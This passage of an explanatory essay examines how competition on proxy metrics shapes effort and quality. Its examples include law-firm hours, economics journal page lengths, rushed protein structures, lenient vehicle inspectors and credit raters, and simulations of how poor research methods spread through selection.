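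Relative rewards are therefore not harmful in themselves. With the right gap between prizes, a tournament does as well as paying each worker for what she produces, and it may be cheaper to run because seeing who did better is often easier than measuring how much each person did. But the firm in this example ranks workers by real output, and it loses workers if it makes the contest too intense. A department that ranks applicants by paper counts is rewarding a proxy, and the gap between getting a post and not depends mostly on how good the job is. Nobody sets that gap to limit applicants' wasted effort, although some reformers would like to, with smaller gaps or lotteries.

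Luck also holds effort back, so the same prizes produce more effort when luck matters less. Lazear and Rosen's firm would respond by narrowing the gap between prizes, but if nobody does, competitors work harder. In a Tullock contest, too, effort rises when the harder worker wins more reliably. If chances depend on the square of effort, two competitors spend 50 each and use up the whole prize of 100. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) notes that the whole prize is used up in every Tullock contest where effort is raised to a power of 2 or more. Reducing the noise in a metric without making it a better proxy for the goal can thus increase the waste.

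There is good evidence that tournaments make people work longer, but it doesn't single out rivalry as the reason. *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019) reports a field experiment in which a tournament prize raised work time and effort by over 80% compared with no financial incentive. Workers put in similar effort for a smaller tournament prize and for a piece rate, which involves no rivals.

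### The rat race

A worker may also put in long hours to avoid seeming less able. In *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, Akerlof (1976) examined economies in which people judge one another by *indicators*, or easily observed proxies. In a *rat race*, the indicator is how hard someone works. Able people work harder than they would like because others would mistake them for less able workers if they slowed down.

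In *Rat Race Redux*, Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) applied the idea to large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so each wants new partners who are inclined to work hard. They can't observe that inclination, but they can count the hours an associate (a junior lawyer) bills to clients.

Suppose 40 hours a week is the sensible amount of work, and becoming a partner adds 100 to any associate's well-being. Each weekly hour beyond 40 takes away 5 from a keen associate and 10 from a reluctant one. Working 45 hours doesn't show that an associate is keen, because a reluctant one would gladly do the same to become a partner. At 50 hours, the extra work cancels the reluctant associate's entire gain, so the firm promotes people who work 50 hours. Keen associates therefore give up 50 of their 100 to show they are keen. One who worked only 45 hours would look reluctant and lose the promotion.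 If becoming a partner were worth 200, the required week would rise to 60 hours, even though the associates would be no different.

Landers and colleagues found support for this account in data they collected from two large firms. *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017) offers a more favorable explanation for the long hours. In its model, even new associates themselves don't know whether they could be good partners. Doing more tasks reveals this sooner, so a heavy workload is useful despite its drawbacks. The model also explains why many firms dismiss associates they don't promote, since each departure makes room to try someone new. The *Rat Race Redux* model doesn't explain these dismissals, because every associate in it becomes a partner.

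Barlevy and Neal also found that lawyers with about ten years' experience who left private practice or the partnership track cut their hours significantly, even though their hourly pay often rose. An audition that had ended would explain this, but a rat race would explain it equally well, since lawyers who worked long hours only to look keen would also cut back once there was no promotion to win. The drop in hours therefore doesn't show whether the long hours served the firm's goal, which is where the two accounts differ.

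### Giving up

Rivalry can also reduce effort. In a two-person Tullock contest for a prize worth 100, a competitor's best response rises with her rival's spending until the rival spends 25. If the rival spends 49, her best response falls to 21, and if the rival spends 100, she should spend nothing. Economists call this the *discouragement effect*.

Rivalry raises effort less when competitors are unequal. If effort is four times as hard for one competitor as for the other, the weaker puts in 4 units and the stronger 16, whereas two competitors as strong as the stronger one would put in 25 each. The stronger one can ease off because the weaker one isn't much of a threat.

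In a larger field, weaker competitors may drop out completely. Someone whose effort costs 20% more than everyone else's still has a reason to compete against two or three rivals. Against nine, who spend about 89 in total, her first unit of effort would add only about 1.13 to her expected winnings and would cost her 1.2, so she does best to put in nothing. The additional rivals have raised the level of ability at which taking part is worthwhile, while her own ability is unchanged.

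Experiments confirm that weaker competitors give up, and they suggest that stronger ones relax less than they should. *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations* (Müller and Schotter, 2010) tested a theory in which effort rises smoothly with ability. The average results fit the theory, but individual low-ability participants did little or nothing, and high-ability participants tried too hard. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) reports a similar asymmetry in darts. Stronger players don't seem to ease off against weak opponents as theory predicts, possibly because they don't expect the weaker player to give up.

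A head start can discourage people too. In the two-stage experiment in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), players bid less in the second stage when one of them had a large lead, but the effect was weaker than predicted and absent when the lead was small. Players who had already spent more also tended to bid more, especially if they were behind, even though money they couldn't recover should not have affected their bids. People who have put years into a contest may also stay in it longer than they should.

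Discouragement limits the total effort that rivals put into a race. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that when rivals compete over several rounds, their total effort is worth less than the prize, although the limit gets closer to the prize's full value as the minimum number of rounds increases. When effort only raises the metric, less of it is wasted if some people give up, but their leaving is a loss if they would have been good at the work itself and were only bad at raising the metric.

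### Longer papers and fewer places

Academic economists compete for space in five leading journals, and publishing there strongly affects their careers. *Nine Facts about Top Journals in Economics* (Card and DellaVigna, 2013) uses submission counts collected from the journals and data on more than 13,000 articles published since 1970.

| Five leading economics journals | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
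| Submissions a year | 2,800 (1990) | 5,800 (2011) |
| Articles published a year | 398 (1976–80) | 307 (2011–12) |
| Acceptance rate | about 15% (1980) | about 6% (2011–12) |
| Average length in standard pages | 16 (early 1970s) | 45.5 (2011–12) |
| Authors per article | 1.3 (early 1970s) | 2.2 (2011–12) |

These authors seem to have competed by putting more into each paper, whereas scientists who race to publish first compete by hurrying. By 2012, an article at the 10th percentile of length was longer than one at the 90th percentile had been in the early 1970s. The extra length also made the competition harder. The journals printed more pages, but not enough to keep up, and Card and DellaVigna suspect that this is a major reason the journals published fewer articles. An author who adds ten pages to improve her own chances takes up space that another paper could have used.

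Submissions kept rising, so economists don't appear to have given up in large numbers. Many of them teamed up. Because each article had more authors, the number of authors published in these journals rose even as the number of articles fell.

It is harder to say how much of this was waste. Many economists blame the length on padding, or on referees who ask for too much. Card and DellaVigna point out that the longest articles received several times as many citations as the shortest, even after allowing for journal, field and age, and suggest that longer papers "may be better papers". On that view, competition made authors improve their work. But citations are also a proxy. A paper with four results may be cited more than a paper with one, without being better than four short papers. The figures also can't separate rivalry from other causes. Even without rivalry, a growing profession would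 submit more papers, and cheaper computing would make each one longer.

Evidence on what the journals reward supports the idea of a race. *Revealed Preferences for Journals*, by Card and DellaVigna, studied two journals that introduced page limits. Before the limits, both were more likely to invite authors of longer papers to revise and resubmit, so authors had a reason to write at length, whether editors valued the extra content or the length itself. At the *American Economic Review*, one of the five, the limit shortened submissions by about 5% and had little or no effect on the length of accepted papers. The *Journal of the European Economic Association*, a step lower in prestige, lost nearly all of its longer submissions. A journal in that position can't easily end the race by itself, because authors can take their long papers elsewhere.

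The same pressure now affects people who haven't started a doctorate. Many applicants to leading economics PhD programmes first spend a couple of years as a professor's research assistant, often for much less than they could earn in finance or technology, in the hope of getting a strong recommendation letter. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, models this market as a tournament for a fixed number of PhD places and asks what happens when AI makes every assistant more productive.

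If 200 assistants with strong letters apply for 100 places, each has a 50% chance. If AI tools then help assistants produce more and better work, and 400 earn strong letters, each has a 25% chance. No professor would gain by holding back, because an assistant without a strong letter would do worse still. Wang calls the result an arms race and shows that everyone could do better if the professors could commit not to escalate. At least part of the productivity gain goes into the competition. It may also go into the wrong work, because assistants have most reason to produce what referees and admissions committees look for, such as another check on a known result, even though a new idea might be worth more.

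Wang's conclusion that assistants' wages stay the same or fall looks doubtful. An assistant who was only just willing to take the job would want a higher wage once the letter was worth less, unless the work had also become easier. The model's central result doesn't depend on this, because with a fixed number of places, more strong letters must mean a lower chance for each.

Wang hasn't tested the model but describes how someone could. If the model is right, then as research assistants adopt AI, successful applicants to the top ten programmes should need more co-authored papers, but the share of assistants who get in should not rise.

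## Does stronger competition lower quality? Measured cases

In most contests, more rivals mean more total effort, but it doesn't follow that the work gets worse. To test whether it does, researchers need a setting where competition varies in strength and quality is measured separately from whatever wins the reward. Structural biology has a better measure of quality than citations, which were all Card and DellaVigna had for judging economics papers.

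Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps to explain what the proteins do and how a drug might act on them. They compete to publish first, and a public database grades their structures by common technical standards. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used those grades to find out whether scientists do worse work on the proteins that attract the most rivals. (This is Carolyn Stein, not the Stein of the earnings model.)

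### When to stop work

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may be working on the same protein, and neither can see how far the other has got. Each decides how many months, m, to spend on the project before publishing. More time gives a better structure, though each month adds less than the one before. Whoever publishes first gets the larger reward. A scientist's expected payoff is

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × her expected share of the credit,

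where P is the project's potential, Q(m) is the fraction of that potential she achieves, and r is the rate at which she discounts later rewards. Another month raises Q, but it delays the reward and makes it likelier that the other scientist publishes first. She should stop when the percentage gain in quality from one more month no longer exceeds the percentage she loses by waiting.

For example, let Q be m/(m + 6) and let r be 1% a month. A scientist with no rival works for 22 months and achieves 78% of the project's potential. Suppose instead there is an even chance that she has a rival working on the same protein. The rival started at most a year before or after her, and whoever publishes second gets nothing. Both scientists then stop after 10 months, when they have achieved 62% of the potential.

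The potential P affects when she stops only indirectly, by attracting rivals, because it multiplies the payoff from every choice equally. Each scientist first decides how much to spend on getting the project started. Both spend more when the potential is higher, so each is more likely to face a rival. The likelier a rival is, the sooner each publishes. The model therefore predicts that the quality of work will be lowest on the most important problems.

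### Grading a protein

Scientists usually determine a protein's structure by growing crystals of the protein, firing X-rays at one and building a model that fits the resulting pattern. Growing the crystals is slow and depends partly on luck. Spending more time on the crystal can give sharper data, and spending more time on the model can improve its fit.

Journals require scientists to deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank, a worldwide archive founded in 1971. Hill and Stein combine three of the archive's quality measures into one index.

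| Measure | What it captures | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | How fine a detail the X-ray data show | Below 1.5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), single atoms are distinct; above 4, their positions mean nothing |
| R-free | How badly the model fits data that the scientist held back while building it | 0 is a perfect fit; a random arrangement of atoms scores about 0.63 |
| Ramachandran outliers | How much of the protein's backbone bends at unlikely angles | Lower is better, since outliers usually come from mistakes |

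The archive calculates or checks all three measures, so scientists can't misreport them. Unlike citations, they don't depend on how interesting the protein is, which makes them better suited to measuring quality.

Hill and Stein also needed to measure how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They started with what a scientist would have known at the time, including the type of protein, the organism and gene it came from, and the number of earlier papers about it. They used a statistical procedure to select, from more than 4,000 such variables, those that best predicted how often other papers would cite the structure in its first three years. They then used this prediction as their measure of the protein's potential. It explains only about 18% of the variation in citation rank, but it uses no information about how well the scientist did the work.

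Hill and Stein's main comparison uses 16,215 newly solved structures from university and industry laboratories. It compares proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. About 6% of the low-potential proteins were in a recorded race, in which two teams had both deposited the structure before either released it. The share was nearly 4 percentage points higher for high-potential proteins. Scientists typically took 1.8 years from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure, but about two and a half months less for high-potential proteins than for low-potential ones. The quality of the high-potential structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. On a bell curve, that would put the average high-potential structure below about three-quarters of the low-potential ones.

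### Haste or difficulty

Important proteins may be harder to solve, which could explain some of the quality gap. Larger proteins are usually harder, but allowing for size reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist to check whether careless scientists were drawn to important proteins. Scientists still did lower-quality work on the more important proteins, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

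Structural genomics groups provide a stronger test. These publicly funded teams solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins for others to use, so they have less reason to care about coming first. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for both groups, so any extra loss of quality among the ordinary laboratories is more likely to come from competition.

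The two groups did work of similar quality on the proteins with the least potential. Quality fell in both groups as potential rose, but it fell 0.4 standard deviations more in the ordinary laboratories. Hill and Stein prefer this figure to the original 0.7 and consider it conservative, because the genomics groups may feel some competition too. The comparison still assumes that hidden difficulties affect both groups equally. The genomics groups mostly chose smaller and less studied proteins, and their average team was nearly twice as large, so they may have handled hard cases better for reasons unrelated to priority.

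A more direct comparison gives a weaker result. Structures from recorded races were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Hill and Stein argue this is because scientists hurry when they fear rivals, while the archive shows only rivals who existed and almost finished. So they also compared human proteins, which attract more races because of their medical uses, with proteins from other organisms. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures took about two months less work and were 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality.

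Taken literally, that result means that raising the probability of a race from zero to one would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Either recorded races capture only a small part of the competition scientists feel, or human proteins differ in some other way that affects quality.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They randomly chose which scientists were told that a rival was almost certainly working on it and which were told that almost certainly nobody else was. Those with a rival said they would finish in 11 months, and those without one said 17. Those with a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions. Answers from more than 8,000 researchers across a range of fields mostly pointed in the same direction. Because the assignment was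 random, this is good evidence that competition changes what scientists say they would do. But scientists may not like to admit to skipping checks, and planned checks fell much less than planned time.

### The price of doing it twice

A rushed result does little harm if the next person can build on it. Hill and Stein give the example of an ornithologist who surveyed egg proteins from 700 species of bird. If he had hurried and published only 350, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. But improving a protein structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting again. Suppose a year's work gives a resolution of 2.5 ångströms and six months' work gives only 3. If one team publishes after six months and another later does the full year's work, the field spends a year and a half on what the first team could have done in a year.

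The difference matters to drug designers, who by one rule of thumb need a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures miss that standard. Later teams have closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing, but the best version of a structure appeared on average four years after the first.

Hill and Stein estimate the cost of rushing by multiplying the number of repeated structures by the cost of solving one (their preferred figure is $120,000). They treat the first, rushed attempt as the waste because a careful first attempt would have made the second unnecessary.

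| Which repeats count | Number of structures | At $80,000 each | At $120,000 each | At $160,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those outside races that fully improved on the original | 18,963 | $1.5 billion | $2.3 billion | $3.0 billion |
| All repeats | 54,816 | $4.4 billion | $6.6 billion | $8.8 billion |

The estimate of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion covers the years since 1971. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. Hill and Stein intend the estimate only as an order of magnitude, and the upper figure is particularly doubtful because it includes repeats that improved nothing. Even the lower figure assumes that a careful first attempt would have prevented every repeat, although some teams might have returned to a protein anyway with better equipment or a new question. The estimate also leaves out the cost to drug developers of waiting for a good structure and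 any benefit of having a rough one sooner. It therefore doesn't show whether science should be less competitive, and Hill and Stein don't take a position on that question.

### What scientists fear

How much a scientist should hurry depends on what she loses by coming second. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured that loss in 1,611 races in the same archive. In each race, two or more teams had independently finished the same structure before any of them released it, so the losers had done the work and missed only being first. Hill and Stein also asked 915 structural biologists what they expected to happen.

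| | What scientists expected | What the archive shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first while a finished paper awaits publication | 25% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 66% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

The losing paper still gets about 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Most of its disadvantage comes from appearing in a less prominent journal. Among papers in the same journal, the losing paper gets only about 5% fewer citations.

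In the earlier example, a scientist with no rival would work for 22 months. With an even chance of a rival, she would work for 17 months if she knew that losing reduces the reward by 21%, but only 13 if she believed that it reduces the reward by 59%. The mistaken belief therefore shortens the project by about as much as the real penalty does. If she learned the true figure, she would slow down to about 17 months even if her rival kept rushing. Removing the rest of the haste would require everyone to stop racing together.

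The fear of losing a race is more reasonable for some scientists than for others. Scientists who lost received 17% fewer citations to their later work, and newcomers who lost received 32% fewer. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, it received 66% of the pair's citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 47%. Winning isn't strictly random, although it is hard to predict from a team's record. The figures also exclude anyone who gave up before depositing a structure, so they cover only races lost at the last moment.

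### Inspectors who need customers

In structural biology, the archive gains nothing by grading generously. Incentives differ when testers compete for the business of the people whose results they measure. Many American states, for example, leave vehicle emissions tests to private garages. The goal is cleaner air, and the metric is whether the car passes. Drivers want to pass regardless of their cars' emissions, and a garage that fails a driver may lose both his testing and his repair business.

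*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations couldn't compete by charging less. Drivers whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. That is a small change, about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail, but over four years it adds up to at least 39,000 extra passes. Bennett and colleagues point out that the dirtiest cars produce a very large share of all emissions.

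The study's best evidence of cheating comes from a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer, but some of the car's self-checks then stay blank until it has been driven for a while. Inspectors could accept two blank checks on cars up to model year 2000 but only one on newer cars, so the trick worked better on older cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of newer ones. New stations, which had customers to win, also responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established stations did.

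As a further check, Bennett and colleagues looked at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles and so have no customers to lose. If competition were the cause, having more neighbours wouldn't raise pass rates at these stations, and it didn't. But their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points per neighbour, a much larger change than at ordinary stations. Fleets in crowded areas probably differ from other fleets, which makes them a poor comparison group. Garages also choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't definitively show that competition is the cause.

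### The first rival

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) argues that the New York effect is small because the first rival causes most of the damage, and stations in New York already had many rivals. In Chile, the government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each town, and many towns have only one. Between 2015 and 2024, it let additional firms into 13 local markets. Barahona and colleagues followed the same older vehicles at the same established stations before and after a new firm entered.

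The share of vehicles passing the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions test alone, it rose by about 5 points from 90%, so the failure rate fell by about half. The rise began about six months before the new station opened, perhaps because the established firm wanted a reputation for easy passes before it faced the new competitor. The rise was largest where there had been a monopoly. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where many stations compete, they too found almost no effect.

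Their model helps explain why a second station matters so much. Suppose two stations share 90 drivers who each pay $12. If both are strict or both are lenient, each gets 45 drivers. If only one is lenient, it gets 60, and the other 30 prefer the strict station's shorter queue. Leniency has an expected cost per car, because the government may take away the station's licence. The table gives one station's profit in dollars.

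| Expected cost of leniency per car | Strict, rival strict | Lenient, rival strict | Strict, rival lenient | Lenient, rival lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 540 | 600 | 360 | 450 |
| $3.20 | 540 | 528 | 360 | 396 |
| $5 | 540 | 420 | 360 | 315 |

At a cost of $2, each station earns more by being lenient whatever its rival does, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. At $5, both stay strict. At $3.20, each does best to copy the other, as in the version of the hockey game where players fear ridicule, and both earn more if both are strict than if both are lenient. A monopolist serving all 90 drivers has no reason to be lenient at any of these costs. Two stations could in principle agree to be strict, but in Chile leniency appeared as soon as there was a second station.

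Following the same car at the same station rules out many of the alternative explanations that weaken the New York study. But 13 markets is a small sample, and the estimates become smaller and less precise when they are not adjusted for each station's long-term trend. Barahona and colleagues also report that air pollution rose by about 20% in places where a competitor entered. This is weaker evidence, because the government mostly added stations where the number of vehicles was growing, and more vehicles would increase pollution even if every inspection were honest.

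### Credit ratings

Firms that issue bonds pay agencies to rate how likely the firms are to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the ratings market, and critics called for more competition. A third agency, Fitch, then grew into a serious rival. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries and years in which Fitch had a larger market share with those in which it had a smaller one.

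Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also tracked investors' required interest rates less closely and were worse at predicting which firms would default. Higher ratings alone could mean that the firms had become safer, but the other two changes are good evidence that the ratings had lost information. Bennett and colleagues observe that a generous rating, like an undeserved pass, can count as good service to the firm that pays for it, even though it harms society.

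It is less clear that Fitch was the cause, because its growth wasn't random and may have been greatest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question, allowing for unobserved differences between industries, and found no evidence that competition had inflated ratings.

### Competition by random assignment

Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding at random who competes. In 2023, Christoph Huber and colleagues published *Competition and Moral Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 45 experiments run together for the study. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally, received 95 designs and picked 45 at random. They then randomly assigned about 18,000 participants to the designs. Each team decided for itself how to create competition and what to count as moral behaviour.

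Competition made behaviour worse on average, but only by about 0.09 standard deviations, and the effect depended heavily on the experimental design. Even after allowing for chance, effects varied between designs by about 1.6 times the typical standard error of a single experiment. With about 400 people in each design, that suggests a spread of roughly 0.16 standard deviations. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs in ten, so someone who had read only one of these experiments could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

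Random assignment makes the average effect stronger causal evidence than anything from New York or the bond market. But the experiments measured only moral behaviour, and a scientist who publishes six months early has done nothing immoral. The participants were also strangers in a brief online task, with no customers to keep and no career at stake. A less scrupulous rival couldn't put them out of business, whereas a fifth of the stations in the New York study stopped inspecting cars during the four years it covered.

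## How selection spreads metric-serving practices without anyone intending it

Suppose a state has 50 strict garages that pass 90% of cars and 50 lenient ones that pass 96%. Twenty of the strict garages lose their customers and close, and the owners of lenient garages open twenty more lenient ones. The average pass rate rises from 93% to about 94%, although no garage has changed the way it tests cars.

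Competition can therefore shift a whole field towards the metric even if nobody responds to the incentive. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue in *The natural selection of bad science* that this has happened to research methods. They compare the process to natural selection because it meets Darwin's three conditions: methods vary between laboratories, methods that yield more papers help scientists get posts, and methods are partly heritable because students learn them from the scientists who got posts. Giraffes' necks grew longer without any giraffe stretching, because long-necked giraffes got more food and had more offspring. Similarly, a field's methods can get worse even if every scientist in it does her honest best.

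### A hundred laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath tested this argument in a simulation of 100 laboratories, none of which ever cheats. Each has a level of care, c, between 1 and 100. (They call it effort, but it means effort on good research, not on the metric.) Careful work takes longer, so a laboratory's chance of starting a study in any one time step is

1 − 0.2 log₁₀ c.

Each laboratory also has a *power*, W, which is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Its chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, the *false-positive rate*, is

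W / (1 + (1 − W)c).

All the laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and a care level of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

Over 100 steps, a laboratory with this level of care tests about 62 new hypotheses. About six are true, and it confirms five of them. It also reports effects for about three of the 56 false ones. The table compares this laboratory with less careful ones.

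| Care | Studies in 100 steps | False-positive rate | True findings published | False findings published | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 5 | 3 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 6 | 14 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 8 | 60 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It even publishes more true findings, because the model assumes a careless laboratory detects real effects just as well. The harm is that readers can't tell its eight true findings from its sixty false ones.

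After each step, the model picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks ten at random again, and the one with the most credit from its publications founds a new laboratory. The new laboratory inherits its founder's methods, occasionally with a small random change. Clancy points out in *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?* that laboratories in this model need to build a record quickly, because they may close before a slow approach succeeds.

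Smaldino and McElreath ran the model for a million steps, 50 times for each setting. When they held power fixed and let care vary between generations, care declined and false findings multiplied. When they held care fixed and let power vary, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 100%, so that every study "confirmed" its hypothesis. They acknowledge that no real laboratory could get away with that. But reviewers can partly check a study's power, for example from its sample size, while false positives are hard to spot. Care could therefore decline even if journals insisted on high power.

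Laboratories in the simulation never change their own methods. Urging scientists to be more careful would therefore do little good in the long run, because those who listened would publish less and train fewer successors.

### What replication changes

Repeating other people's studies ought to help, since it exposes false findings. Smaldino and McElreath tested replication in their model under conditions that strongly favored it. Journals published every replication, whatever the result, and each earned half as much credit as a new finding. A laboratory gained a little credit if someone confirmed its finding, but if a replication failed, it lost 100 times the credit that a new finding earned.

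In the 2016 paper, laboratories began with replications as 1% of their studies. This share rose slowly to about 8%, but care still collapsed. The 8% figure resulted from a coding error. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found that the original program had ignored each laboratory's own replication rate. With the error fixed, nearly all studies were replications after about 730,000 steps, but the share then fell again.

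Differences in expected credit explain this rise and fall. A new study by a careful laboratory has only a 12.5% chance of producing a publishable result, while a replication is certain to earn half a credit. Leaving aside later bonuses and penalties, a replication earns four times as much credit on average. But it earns the same credit however carelessly the laboratory does it, so quick replicators outcompete thorough ones, and care declines. Eventually laboratories are so careless that more than half of their new studies give positive results. New studies then earn more credit on average than replications, and the laboratories that concentrate on them take over. In the corrected model, rewarding replications by number contributes to the decline in care.

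In *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'* (2023), Smaldino and McElreath accept the error but maintain their conclusions. These conclusions rest partly on other runs that the error didn't affect, where a quarter or half of all studies had to be replications. Care declined more slowly in those runs but still fell to its lowest level.

Carelessness can spread even when it lowers the average score, because the top scorers start the new laboratories. Suppose careful laboratories score 8 each and careless ones 20, but replications expose nine out of ten careless ones, which lose 100 each. The careless laboratories then average −70, but the one that wasn't exposed still has 20 and beats every careful one. Smaldino and McElreath found the same pattern when they compared laboratories with care levels of 75 and 15. With enough replication, the careful ones could do better on average,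 but the highest scorers were careless.

Smaldino and McElreath expect their main result to hold either if negative results are harder to publish or if less care means more output. On the first condition, *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019) notes that journals have become more willing to publish negative results. If journals published everything, the least careful laboratory in the table would have a much smaller advantage, but it would still have 100 papers to the most careful one's 62. The model leaves out a lot that matters in a real career, such as the importance of a scientist's topic and what her peers think of her, and Smaldino and McElreath didn't test the full range of possible settings.

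"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this figure didn't improve over the period, even though the psychologist Jacob Cohen had drawn attention to the problem in 1962. Decades of advice hadn't worked. The reviews are weaker evidence for selection, because power could also be low because small studies are cheap and many researchers misunderstand statistics. Power also stayed low without getting worse, whereas care in the paper's model declines to its minimum.

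### Competitors who value the goal

One possible reason real methods don't become as bad as they could be is that scientists care about getting things right. The laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model can't act on that concern. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) adds the concern by combining selection with the multitask model. In its simulation, each of 100 competitors inherits a *practice*, or way of working, and chooses how much effort to put into it.

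The metric and the goal are two arrows from the same point, as in Baker's measure of distortion, and γ is the angle between them. A practice is a third arrow, at an angle θ from the metric, and its length is the competitor's effort, e. She produces

metric value = e cos θ

goal value = e cos(γ − θ).

Let the angle γ between the metric and the goal be 45 degrees, and let effort be 10. A practice aimed straight at the metric scores 10 on the metric and 10 cos 45° = 7.07 on the goal. One aimed straight at the goal scores 7.07 on the metric and 10 on the goal, and one halfway between scores 9.24 on both. With a worse metric, at 90 degrees from the goal, the practice aimed at the metric contributes nothing to the goal. At 135 degrees it does harm, scoring −7.07 on the goal.

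A *survival threshold* on the metric separates winners from losers. If competition is 0.9 on Braganza's scale, only the top 10% win, and if it is 0.3, the top 70% do. In each step, competitors adjust their effort after seeing how everyone else is doing. Each loser then has a chance of being permanently replaced, which is 10% in the main runs. The replacement inherits the practice of a randomly chosen winner, give or take a couple of degrees, but her talent, which determines how hard she finds it to make an effort, is drawn anew.

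Competitors dislike falling below the threshold more than they like exceeding it by the same amount. They may also have *intrinsic motivation*, meaning they get satisfaction from each unit of goal value they produce, whether or not it helps them win.

### How much competition is best

Braganza first ran the simulation for 100 steps with γ at 45 degrees and no intrinsic motivation. Results for the goal were best when competition was about 0.6. People made little effort when competition was lower, and many gave up when it was higher, as in the contests between unequal rivals. Those with goal-serving practices were especially likely to give up, because they had to work harder for the same score. Some talented competitors lost their places although they were doing more for the goal than many of the winners.

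Competition in the simulation removes people with little talent as well as people who serve the goal. Each generation inherits practices but not talent, so only the shift in practices builds up.

The best level of competition was still about 0.7 when Braganza switched selection off, so discouragement explains most of this result. The result also depends on a reasonably good metric. When γ was 90 degrees, average scores on the metric again peaked at about 0.6, but performance on the goal was best with far less competition. Officials who used the metric to set the level of competition would have set it much too high.

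In the long runs, which lasted 10,000 steps, Braganza gave competitors a moderate intrinsic motivation. The best level of competition was about 0.2, lower than in the short runs. The runs differed in motivation as well as length, so the extra time may not explain the whole drop. Practices moved towards the metric, as in Smaldino and McElreath's model, but stopped before they reached it.

A simpler version of the model shows why they stop. Let each unit of metric value and each unit of goal value be worth 1 to a competitor, and let an effort of e cost her e²/10. With γ at 45 degrees, her best effort is

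e = 5 × [cos θ + cos(45° − θ)].

| Angle of practice from the metric | Effort | Metric value | Goal value | Her own net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (all metric) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 11.25° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 45° (all goal) | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |

The practice that scores highest on the metric is 11.25 degrees away from the metric's direction. A practice aimed directly at the metric produces more metric value per unit of effort, but people find the work less worthwhile and do less of it. Competitors near 11 degrees therefore win most often and leave the most successors. The winning angle would be about 15 degrees if competitors cared twice as much about the goal, and zero if they didn't care about it at all.

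In Braganza's full simulation, too, the final practice depended on the quality of the metric and the strength of intrinsic motivation. Competition mainly determined how quickly the group got there. Reducing competition would then give a reformer more time to improve the metric, but it wouldn't by itself improve the final practice. It would still make people happier, since fewer of them would be below the threshold.

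Recruiting people who care about the goal should help, but an organisation that judges them by its metric may not notice the benefit. When γ is above 90 degrees, intrinsic motivation can lead people to contribute more to the goal while scoring lower on the metric, so the most dedicated people may look like poor performers.

### Lock-in and choice

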